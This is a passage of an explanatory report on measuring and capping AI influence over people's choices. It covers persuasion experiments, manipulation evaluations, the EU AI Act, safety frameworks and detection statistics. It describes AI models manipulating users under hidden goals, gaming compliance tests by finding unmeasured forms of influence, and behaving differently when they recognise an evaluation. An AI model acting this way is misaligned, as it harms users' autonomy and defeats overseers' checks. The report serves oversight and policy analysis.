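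Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested something closer to voting by having AI models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that in the American experiment, about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is well below the average for policy issues, perhaps because most voters already had firm views of both candidates, but more than a television-style advert usually achieves.

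These numbers would be smaller if the AI were compared with another persuader. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave their control group a chat with an AI about a neutral subject, which removes any effect of chatting to an AI or of answering the same question twice. They then had human persuaders do the same task as the AI.

| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat |
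|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their conversations. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans.

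This AI would exceed a 10-point limit if the baseline were the neutral chat, but not if it were any of the human groups, even the ordinary members of the public.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Limiting the AI to human length and speed reduced its influence by about 4 points, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people were persuaded, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

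Comparing a chatbot with static text is a stricter test than comparing it with a neutral chat. In their British experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI, which moved them about 7 points. Conversation with the same models added only 3 to 4 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction had no clear advantage over a generic message in two American studies. The British experiments were much larger, so they are better evidence that conversation adds something. But both results suggest that a good part of the effect comes from the arguments and would occur without a chatbot.

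### Petitions, donations and purchases

Evidence about actions is more relevant than evidence about opinions to a limit on AI influence. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and submitted the form. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the probability of signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. These shifts in the distribution of choices are total variation distances of 0.128 and 0.197.

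Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on petition signatures was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship, but other results also suggest that the link is weak. Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of eight ways to gain signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. In these cases the AI was largely getting people to act on a view they already held, an effect that would show up in a measure of choices but not in a measure of preference drift.

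In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

The largest shift comes from the book-buying experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, in which 2,012 frequent eBook readers each chose an eBook to receive. Choosing at random would have resulted in a sponsored book 20% of the time, and few experiments have a baseline known in advance. The second column of figures shows how accurately people identified the promoted books afterwards, where anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

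| How the seller promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

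The persuasive chatbot shifted choices by 41 percentage points relative to the known baseline, 39 relative to the search page and 34 relative to the neutral chatbot. The KL divergence from the known baseline is about 0.4 nats, nearly 19 times that of the earlier job-offer example. An observer who saw only whether each person picked a sponsored book would need two or three choices to collect one nat of evidence that the chatbot had influenced them, compared with more than forty in the job-offer example.

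Low stakes probably help explain the size of the effect. About two-thirds of participants took a dollar when offered it in place of their book, which suggests that many did not care much which book they got. The petitions and donations also required little of people. None of these experiments shows that an AI could shift choices about jobs or surgery by 40 points, and it would be unethical to run an experiment to test that.

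### Advice on personal problems

The best evidence on more serious choices comes from a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice.

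The 75.6% of participants who said they followed the AI's advice may include people who would have acted anyway, such as someone who already meant to see a doctor when the AI suggested it. Measuring the shift would require comparing how many people took the same step with and without the advice. The control group does not provide that comparison, because its members received advice about hobbies rather than problems; 59.5% of them said they followed it, a difference of 16 points. A cleaner comparison within the trial found that giving GPT-4o personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. All of these figures depend on what people remembered and were willing to report.

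More worryingly, people seemed no less likely to follow advice when it mattered more. The researchers used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommendation was, and found no clear relationship between these ratings and whether people followed it. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what the AI suggested. But the quality of advice does affect whether people accept it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few participants adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

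### Suggestions nobody asked for

Unlike the AI in the persuasion experiments, a writing assistant can influence people without arguing for a position. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant whose suggested words favored one side. The slant affected both the opinions they wrote and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

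Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues extended this work in 2026 with 2,582 people, who wrote about topics such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Their abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), reports that participants' attitudes converged on the AI's position. The slanted suggestions had more effect than static text, and most people were unaware of the effect. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Since a five-point scale has four steps, that is about 12 points out of 100, roughly as much as an AI achieves by arguing openly for a political position. The comparison is loose,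 because the issues and questions differed, but it gives little support to the idea that only deliberate argument can have a large influence.

### Tests for harmful manipulation

AI companies have begun to run such experiments on their own models. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One version of Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal of steering them towards a particular conclusion, and instructions to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The control group read cards slanted towards the same conclusion.

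Comparing the AI with the cards is a far stricter test than comparing it with a neutral chat, because it measures only what the AI adds to one-sided text. On investments, both versions of the model were more effective than the cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to stake a small bonus. On health, the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening what people already believed. The health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, and this may explain part of the difference between topics.

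The researchers report their results as odds ratios, and the shift that an odds ratio implies depends on the starting probability. An odds ratio of 2 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.67, a shift of 17 percentage points, but raises 0.05 only to 0.095, a shift of 4.5 points. A developer therefore also needs the control group's probability to compare such a result with a limit on shifts.

On public policy, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% without the instructions. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's beliefs or their willingness to sign a petition. Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less effective. Counting manipulative techniques shows whether a model is behaving badly, but it's a poor way to measure how much people's choices change.

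### How long the effects last

After people talk to an AI, their opinions partly return to what they were before. In the first experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift a month after talking to GPT-4o. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month.

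Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longer and found that, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. The AI therefore kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, although one might have expected opinions formed under a rapid stream of claims to fade faster than those formed in a slower exchange. When the researchers offered people a new chance to donate to charity about four and a half months after the conversations, neither those who had talked to the AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

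A limit on lasting changes in what people want would therefore permit most of these conversations, since each left a lasting shift of perhaps 2 points. But someone who signed the petition in March has still signed it in December, even if the opinion behind that decision has faded, so a limit on influence over decisions has to count the shift at the moment of choosing. Finding out what happens when people return to the AI before the first effect has worn off requires studies of repeated use.

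### Warnings and awareness

The evidence that people can discount an influence once they know about it is weak, so disclosure may not remove the need for a numerical limit. In the book experiment, the warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the biased writing assistant beforehand and debriefed others afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

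Telling people about the promotion afterward also makes little difference. When researchers in the book study revealed which titles they had promoted, then among people the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points. Most of them may have been happy with their choice, or people may tend to defend what they have already chosen.

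Awareness sometimes does help people resist persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. Believing that the speaker is on the other side may give people a reason to reject its claims, which a "Sponsored" label does not. If so, this protection has a drawback, because the AI in that experiment was arguing for the consensus among economists.

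### Helpful systems and neutral ones

Most of these experiments tested an AI that was trying to change people's minds, so they can't show how much an ordinary assistant shifts choices. The argument that no helpful AI can avoid shifting choices depends on evidence from systems that aren't trying to persuade, and there is less of that evidence.

In the advice trial's control group, the chatbot had no instructions except to keep the conversation on hobbies, yet it offered about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, and nearly six in ten people said they had followed some. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested AI advice on decisions where people commonly make mistakes, such as continuing with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. The researchers randomly assigned 3,793 British and American adults to see AI advice automatically,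 to click for it, to see advice that prompted them to reflect, or to have no AI. The AI could reduce people's biases, a shift most people would presumably welcome, but the size of the reduction depended on the design and the bias.

The effect of a neutral AI can vanish when compared with other sources of help. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that people who researched political questions with a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web. Both groups learned something, but the AI added roughly nothing compared with a search engine. The neutral chatbot in the book experiment likewise differed little from the search page. Helpful systems therefore do shift choices compared with no help, but when people would otherwise have used another tool, neutral systems appear to shift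 choices much less than persuasive ones do.

### How much people differ

An average shift can hide large differences between people. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, participants who initially disagreed with the AI's position moved 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 for all participants. In the most persuasive conditions, those who initially disagreed moved 26.5 points. The difference is partly because someone who already agrees at 90 out of 100 has only 10 points left to move. A limit of 10 points on the average shift would therefore permit much larger shifts among people who initially disagree.

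Other differences are harder to explain. In the advice trial, religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice. The trial does not show why, though these groups may have asked about problems on which advice is easier to follow. In the manipulation tests, results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, but the direction varied. Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs about policy and health, but more likely to commit to action. A company that tested its model only in Britain could therefore seriously misjudge its influence elsewhere.

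Even these subgroup figures are averages. Signatures could rise by 20 percentage points because each person's probability of signing rose by 0.2, or because a fifth of people went from certain to refuse to certain to sign, a shift of 1, while the rest did not change. The experiment's results would be identical, but a cap on the shift in each person's choice could permit only the first case.

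## Setting a limit: caps, budgets and tolerance levels

Anyone setting a limit has to decide how to count shifts at different times, as well as whose shifts count. Suppose that, without an AI, a woman would support a plan for a new road with probability 0.5 in each of the next ten weeks. A cap limits the shift in any one week. An influence budget limits the total of the ten weekly shifts. A speed limit restricts how much the shift can change from one week to the next. The table applies a cap of 0.1, a budget of 0.5 and a speed limit of 0.05 a week to three ways an AI might influence her.

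| Effect on the probability that she supports the road | Cap | Budget | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up by 0.3 for one week, then back to normal | Forbids | Allows (total 0.3) | Forbids |
| Up by 0.08 at once, and it stays there | Allows | Forbids (total 0.8) | Forbids |
| Up by a further 0.03 every week, reaching 0.3 | Forbids | Forbids (total 1.65) | Allows |

The budget gives her little protection if the vote on the road falls in the week of the spike. The speed limit gives her time to notice that her views are changing, but it doesn't limit how far they eventually move. The cap prevents large shifts, but the AI can keep her views shifted by just under the cap indefinitely.

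A floor on the person's remaining power would protect options, such as the nurse's registration, that the other limits don't cover. The floor can be absolute or relative to a baseline. With an absolute floor of 2 bits, an AI could reduce someone's sixteen guaranteed options to four, whereas a relative floor would protect all sixteen.

Since nobody can predict an AI's effects exactly, a designer may prefer to limit the probability of exceeding a cap. A rule might allow at most a 1% chance of shifting any user's choice by more than 0.1. This rule would permit the remark about the weather, despite its tiny chance of changing somebody's values. But with a million users, it would also allow shifts above the cap for about 10,000 of them, and it doesn't limit the size of those shifts.

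Any of these limits can be so loose that it has no effect. Frey and Ethayarajh point out that their tolerance for lost information is trivial if it is at least as large as the information people could use to begin with. A cap of 0.5 cannot restrain an AI when the baseline probability is 0.5, because the probability cannot shift by more than that.

### The bounded-influence constraint

Kanwal and Tran combine a budget with a maximum at each step. Their formula compares a person's preferences at step t, written θₜ, under two policies, or rules for how the AI behaves. One is the AI's actual policy, π, and the other is a baseline policy, π₀. The divergence at step t is

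Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀]),

where E is the average over everything that might happen under that policy and d is some measure of distance. The AI may use a policy only if

Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ c at every step.

Kanwal and Tran write the maximum, c, as δ_max. The right distance depends on how one represents preferences. If nobody can observe preferences directly, they suggest comparing how people would act on them in a fixed decision, which amounts to comparing choice distributions.

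Kanwal and Tran's maximum limits the total distance from the baseline, although they introduce it as a way to limit the speed of change. Suppose c is 0.1. An AI could raise the probability that the woman supports the road to 0.1 above the baseline one week and lower it to 0.1 below the baseline the next. She would have moved by 0.2 in a week without the AI breaking the rule, but a change of 0.11 spread over ten years would break it. A speed limit would restrict the difference between one week's shift and the next. The formula follows both policies from the beginning. It would come close to a speed limit if the baseline instead restarted from the person's current state at every step.

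The budget has no effect if it is at least the cap multiplied by the number of steps. With a cap of 0.1 and 52 weekly steps, for example, any budget of 5.2 or more is redundant. Measuring daily instead of weekly makes the same year of influence use about seven times as much of the budget, so a value of B can't be interpreted without the length of a step. A lasting change also counts again at every later step, so a permanent shift of 0.1 uses 5.2 of the budget if it happens in the first week but only 0.1 if it happens in the last. An AI could therefore use less of its budget by delaying lasting influence until the end of the period.

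A more serious problem is that the formula averages preferences before comparing them, so opposite shifts cancel out. Suppose everyone would support the road with probability 0.5 without the AI, and the AI moves half of them to 0.9 and the other half to 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so Δ is zero and the AI passes even with a budget of zero, although it has moved every person by 0.4. A system that polarises its users could therefore pass. So could one that pushes a single user hard in a direction chosen by coin toss, because the formula also averages over the different ways that user's year might go.

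One fix is to compare the whole distribution of preferences instead of the averages. The Wasserstein distance does this by finding the least average movement that would turn one distribution into the other, which is 0.4 in this example. But the distance would be zero if an AI made supporters and opponents change places, because the overall distribution would stay the same. Detecting this requires comparing each person with their own baseline, which can only be estimated with a model.

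Kanwal and Tran leave the numbers, the distance and the baseline open. They say that each choice involves both factual assumptions and value judgements.

### Where a number could come from

People's choices vary even without an AI. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that hunger and arousal change how patient people are and how they weigh risks, and that people express different preferences when asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. If the probability that someone orders a salad normally varies by about 0.05 from day to day, a cap of 0.05 would limit the AI to about as much influence as a passing mood has. But moods shift choices in different directions. Across a hundred independent choices, their average effect would typically shrink to about 0.005, while an AI that always pushed the same way would still have an average effect of 0.05. Ordinary variation may therefore justify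 a cap on the AI's influence over a single choice, but not a budget covering many choices.

A cap could also be based on how much human advisers influence people. Human persuaders have moved opinions by roughly 5 to 10 points out of 100 compared with a neutral chat, so a cap of 10 points on opinion ratings would limit an AI to what skilled people achieve. Using the human as the baseline would be less strict, because the AI could shift opinions as much as the human does plus another 10 points. But a cap that is acceptable for one adviser may be too high for an AI that replaces most advisers. A canvasser talks to a few dozen people a day, and other canvassers work for the other side, while an AI may have millions of conversations and push the same way in all of them.

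The stakes of a decision allow a more exact calculation. If the best and worst outcomes of a choice differ in value by R, a shift with total variation distance d can lower the expected value by at most d × R. A designer who will accept an expected loss of at most L per decision can therefore set the cap at

c = L / R.

Suppose L is £5. If the worst film on offer is worth £5 less to the viewer than the best, the cap is 1, which is no limit. If the best and worst outcomes of buying a used car differ by £2,000, the cap is 0.0025. If those of choosing a pension differ by £50,000, it is 0.0001. This method at least derives the cap from something people can debate. But somebody still has to choose L, and many important decisions have no price. The calculated loss is also zero when an AI steers someone between two equally good careers.

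Reversibility can justify a higher cap, because a mistake that people can undo does them less harm. Someone who cancels a bad subscription after a month loses a month's fee, while an operation may be permanent. This reasoning only works if people who have been influenced would want to reverse the decision. An AI that changed what they wanted could make them certain they would never cancel, even though they were free to. Reversibility is therefore a better reason to relax a limit on decisions than a limit on preference drift.

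A person can also consent to a larger shift. A smoker might ask an AI to push as hard as it can about cigarettes and not at all about politics. Consent seems the best justification for a large influence because it relies on the person's own judgement, but an AI could influence the consent too. Under reflective endorsement, another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints, people judge how things went by the preferences they hold at the end. If the AI has shaped those preferences, their approval is weak evidence. It would be safer to ask people beforehand, away from the AI, and to let their consent expire. Even then, Alice's two requests about junk food show that a person's earlier and later wishes can conflict.

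None of these considerations gives a single number, but a designer could combine them. The designer could base the cap roughly on how much human advisers shift people's choices, lower it where stakes are high or decisions are irreversible, and raise it where a person has asked for more.

### The objection that any line is arbitrary

The exact value of any cap is arbitrary. A cap of 0.10, for example, allows a shift of 0.10 but not one of 0.11, although there is no important difference between the two.

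Medical ethics faced a similar problem over consent to treatment. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that a person acts autonomously only if they act intentionally, understand the action, and are free of controlling influence. Understanding and freedom from control are matters of degree. Influences range from coercion, such as a credible threat that the person cannot resist, which is always controlling, to persuasion by reasons, which never is. Manipulation covers the range between them, and some forms of it are easy enough to resist that the person's action remains largely their own.

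Faden and Beauchamp require only that an action be *substantially* free of control for consent to be valid. Illness, family and doctors all exert some pressure on patients, so hardly any could give valid consent if it required a complete absence of control. The exact threshold is a practical matter, which people can settle by considering what the consent is for.

This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, because a limit's exact position can be arbitrary even when its general region is not. It is hard to explain why the driving age should be 17 rather than 18, but there are clear reasons it shouldn't be 7. Likewise, there may be little reason to choose a cap of 0.10 over 0.11, but there are reasons to prefer either to 0.9.

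However, the reply doesn't show that the threshold should be based on the size of the shift. Faden and Beauchamp's continuum concerns how hard an influence is to resist, while a shift measures how much the choice changes, and an influence often ranks high on one and low on the other. The doctor's honest report of a bad test result greatly changes the patient's choice without controlling the patient. A threat that the patient ignores produces no shift, even though it was an attempt at coercion. Faden and Beauchamp's argument supports drawing thresholds on a continuum, and it also suggests that a cap on shifts needs an exception for accurate and relevant information.

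An exact numerical limit also gives an AI that pursues other goals a reason to shift choices by just under that amount. A vaguer standard such as "substantial" avoids this problem but leaves developers unsure in advance whether a product complies.

### The legal counterpart

European law uses the vaguer standard. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans the sale, supply or use of AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if two further conditions hold. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The distorted behaviour must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

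*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* defines "appreciable impairment" as a substantial reduction in the ability to make informed and autonomous decisions, beyond minor or negligible effects. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. It can apply even if nobody intended the distortion, including when a system learned manipulative techniques in training without its developer wanting it to.

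The guidelines borrow their test from consumer law, based on how a practice would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. The test is not statistical, so an authority doesn't have to prove that the practice affected a certain percentage of people. If a system tailors its manipulation to each person, the authority may consider its effect on particular individuals instead. The Commission lists factors for judging whether harm is significant: severity, cumulative effects, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, and the harm's duration and reversibility. Several of these could justify a numerical cap, but the guidelines leave authorities to weigh them case by case.

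The ban and a cap on shifts would often give different results. Under the guidelines, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban, however much it changes behaviour, because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. The chatbot that moved choices of eBook by about 40 points would probably fall outside the ban for the same reason, though it might still break consumer law, which has no such harm threshold. An AI that used accurate arguments to shift a million votes by 0.1 each would probably count as lawful persuasion.

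Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised a draft of the Act for leaving its main terms undefined and for covering behaviour but not preferences. An AI could change what people want now and affect what they do much later, and the connection might go unrecognised under the law. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, written while the Act was still a proposal, added that small changes in behaviour can grow into large changes in a person's life, and proposed counting lost time and lost autonomy as harms. The final text still refers to behaviour. The guidelines partly address these criticisms. Their account of impairment includes how people form opinions and beliefs, and they count cumulative effects and allow for harm that may take time to appear, but they do not make preference drift an offence in itself.

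The ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU amended the AI Act in June 2026. The changes postponed some obligations but kept the law's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026). They also added a ban on AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, still lists harmful manipulation first among the nine practices now prohibited.

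### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

Some AI companies publish frameworks that list which model abilities would require extra precautions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes its description of models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". As in the Commission's guidelines, the word "substantially" sets how much change counts, without a number. The threshold also concerns what a model could do if misused, so it is closer to a limit on capacity than to a limit on how much the model influences its ordinary users.

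The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps harmful manipulation as one of its areas of severe risk. It introduces a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks, but does not yet have a tracked level for manipulation. Alert thresholds, which may draw on test results and expert opinion, are supposed to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model crosses an alert threshold but Google DeepMind judges it is still far from the critical level, the company may change the threshold.

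The company may still release a model that reaches the critical level. It considers, among other things, whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, in which case its own model probably adds little risk. This makes competitors' models part of the baseline. If several companies reasoned this way, each could release a more persuasive model on the grounds that the others already had, and the total influence could rise even though each release added little.

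Google DeepMind (2026) describes its manipulation threshold as exploratory. Its experiments on harmful manipulation produce numbers, but the published description of the threshold doesn't specify what result would cross it. The company acknowledges in the framework that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new tier but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

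OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to its other policies. The first version of the framework, from 2023, had included persuasion among the risks it tracked, and the most serious level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework again, after a model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

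### How small a shift anyone can detect

A numerical limit requires someone to detect when an AI exceeds it. The usual method is to assign people at random to the AI or to the baseline and compare the share in each group who choose some option. Suppose the share is p in one group and q in the other. Experimenters commonly ask for 80% power, meaning that they would detect a real difference of that size four times in five, and a 5% significance level, meaning that they would see a false difference one time in twenty. Each group then needs about

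n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

people. The table gives the result when p is 50%.

| Size of the shift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 385 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.1 point | 3.9 million |
| 0.01 point | 390 million |

Detecting a shift a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. Detecting a 1-point shift takes about 78,000 people in total, roughly the number who took part in the largest set of persuasion experiments so far. The last row corresponds to the cap of 0.0001 for choosing a pension. More serious decisions should have lower caps, but it is harder to tell whether an AI has kept to a lower cap. Shifts from a low baseline are easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes only about 2,300 people per group.

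Showing that an AI complies can be as hard as catching a violation. If the cap is 10 points and the AI's true shift is 9, distinguishing the two takes about 30,000 people per group, even with a test that looks only for shifts below the cap. A developer could make this easier by keeping its AI well below the cap.

Each of these experiments also measures only the average shift for one kind of decision. Testing for a 1-point shift on a hundred topics in each of ten groups of users would take about 78 million participants if each took part once. Even if the AI had no effect, about 50 of the 1,000 tests would be positive by chance. A regulator could allow for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, but that would take even more participants. Designers can therefore aim for a cap below roughly one percentage point on a typical choice, but outsiders can rarely enforce one by experiment.

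### Who sets the limit and who checks it

A company with hundreds of millions of users could run much larger experiments than any regulator, by varying its AI's behaviour at random among real users. But the company may profit from the influence it would be measuring, so a regulator could set the limit, choose the decisions to test and require the company to hand over the records. Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. Complaints work better for gross manipulation than for small shifts, because someone whose probability of choosing a pension has risen by a percentage point has no way of knowing.

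The problem gets worse if the AI understands the limit better than the people who check compliance. Suppose the rule caps the change in how often people choose each option on a list. An AI could leave those frequencies alone and influence which options get onto the list. Or it could change people's preferences in ways that affect their decisions only after the measurement ends. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to deceive, because an AI trained with rewards for both influence and passing the test will tend to find forms of influence the test doesn't measure.

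An AI may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. The Commission's guidelines describe a system that learns to recognise an evaluation and pauses its undesired behaviour until the evaluation is over, and they warn that this defeats human oversight. Checkers can make this evasion harder by measuring influence during ordinary use and not announcing which decisions they will examine.

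Checkers also need an estimate of influence that doesn't come from the AI. In Kanwal and Tran's framework, the system infers people's preferences from its interactions with them. If checkers used the same inferences to judge whether the system had kept within its budget, errors in those inferences would hide breaches. Kanwal and Tran separate what the AI chooses to do from how designers arrange the interaction, such as how it presents options and asks for input. Checkers can examine that arrangement without understanding the AI in detail. For example, they could check how often it may contact people, whether it may raise political subjects unprompted and how long its replies may be. Such rules are crude and limit shifts in people's choices only loosely, but checkers can verify them without a study of 39,000 participants.

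Legislators, officials and voters may consult AI systems about how strict the limit should be. Even a small shift in their decisions on this question could loosen the limit for every other decision, so there is a case for making the cap strictest on this question, or for keeping AI advice out of it.

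## How small shifts add up across decisions and people

A cap limits what an AI does to one decision, but someone who uses an AI every day may make thousands of decisions with it. Suppose the cap is 0.01 and the AI advises on 100 decisions. The total effect could be slight or a complete change, since 100 × 0.01 = 1. Its size depends partly on how predictable the person was beforehand and partly on whether the shifts all point the same way. The calculations here assume that the cap stays constant and that the person does not become easier to influence with use. If the person did become easier to influence, the totals would be larger.

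### A hundred decisions by one person

To find the largest possible total, imagine two versions of the same person, one with the AI and one without. For each decision, draw a random number between 0 and 1 and let both versions use it. If the person would choose B with probability 0.30 alone and 0.31 with the AI, each version chooses B when the number falls below its own probability. The two versions then differ only when the number lies between 0.30 and 0.31, which happens 1% of the time. Under a cap of c, they agree on any one decision with probability at least 1 − c, and on all T decisions with probability at least (1 − c)^T. The total variation distance between two distributions never exceeds the probability that such paired draws differ, so

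shift in the whole sequence ≤ 1 − (1 − c)^T.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), a paper on testing whether experts' predictions add information beyond the recorded data, proves the formula this way for independent coin flips. The argument also works when later decisions depend on earlier ones, because the two versions share the same history until they first differ. In that case, the cap must hold for each decision whatever the person has chosen so far.

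With c = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is about 0.63. The AI reaches this bound if a person who would always have chosen A now chooses B 1% of the time, because the probability of at least one B in 100 decisions rises from zero to about 63%. This matters when a single B can do serious harm, such as when B means lending one's savings to a stranger.

The result is very different for someone who chooses B half the time and whom the AI moves from 0.50 to 0.51. The KL divergence of that shift is 0.0002 nats, and KL divergence adds up over decisions, so 100 of them come to 0.02 nats. Pinsker's inequality, which Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, lists among the standard results, converts this into a limit on total variation distance:

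shift in the whole sequence ≤ √(KL/2) = √(0.02/2) = 0.1.

Because the divergence grows in proportion to T, this bound grows only with the square root of T.

| Number of decisions | B moves from 0 to 0.01 | B moves from 0.50 to 0.51 | Pinsker bound for 0.50 to 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
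| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The two cases differ because of how much the person's choices already varied. If someone always chose A, a single B must be due to the AI. If they chose at random, they would pick B about 50 times in 100 without the AI, give or take 5, so one extra B can't be distinguished from the usual variation.

Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that also covers the cases in between. If the probability of B moves from p to q, the shift over T decisions is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of

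1, T|p − q| and √T |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q)).

The second expression grows in proportion to T and applies while B remains rare. For a move from 0 to 0.01, it applies for about the first 50 decisions. For a move from 0.50 to 0.51, the square root applies from the start.

A designer can't work out the total shift from the sizes of the individual shifts alone. Kontorovich proves that for any estimate based only on those sizes, the gap between the upper and lower limits must widen with the square root of the number of decisions. Capping the KL divergence partly solves this because it limits shifts towards unlikely options more strictly.

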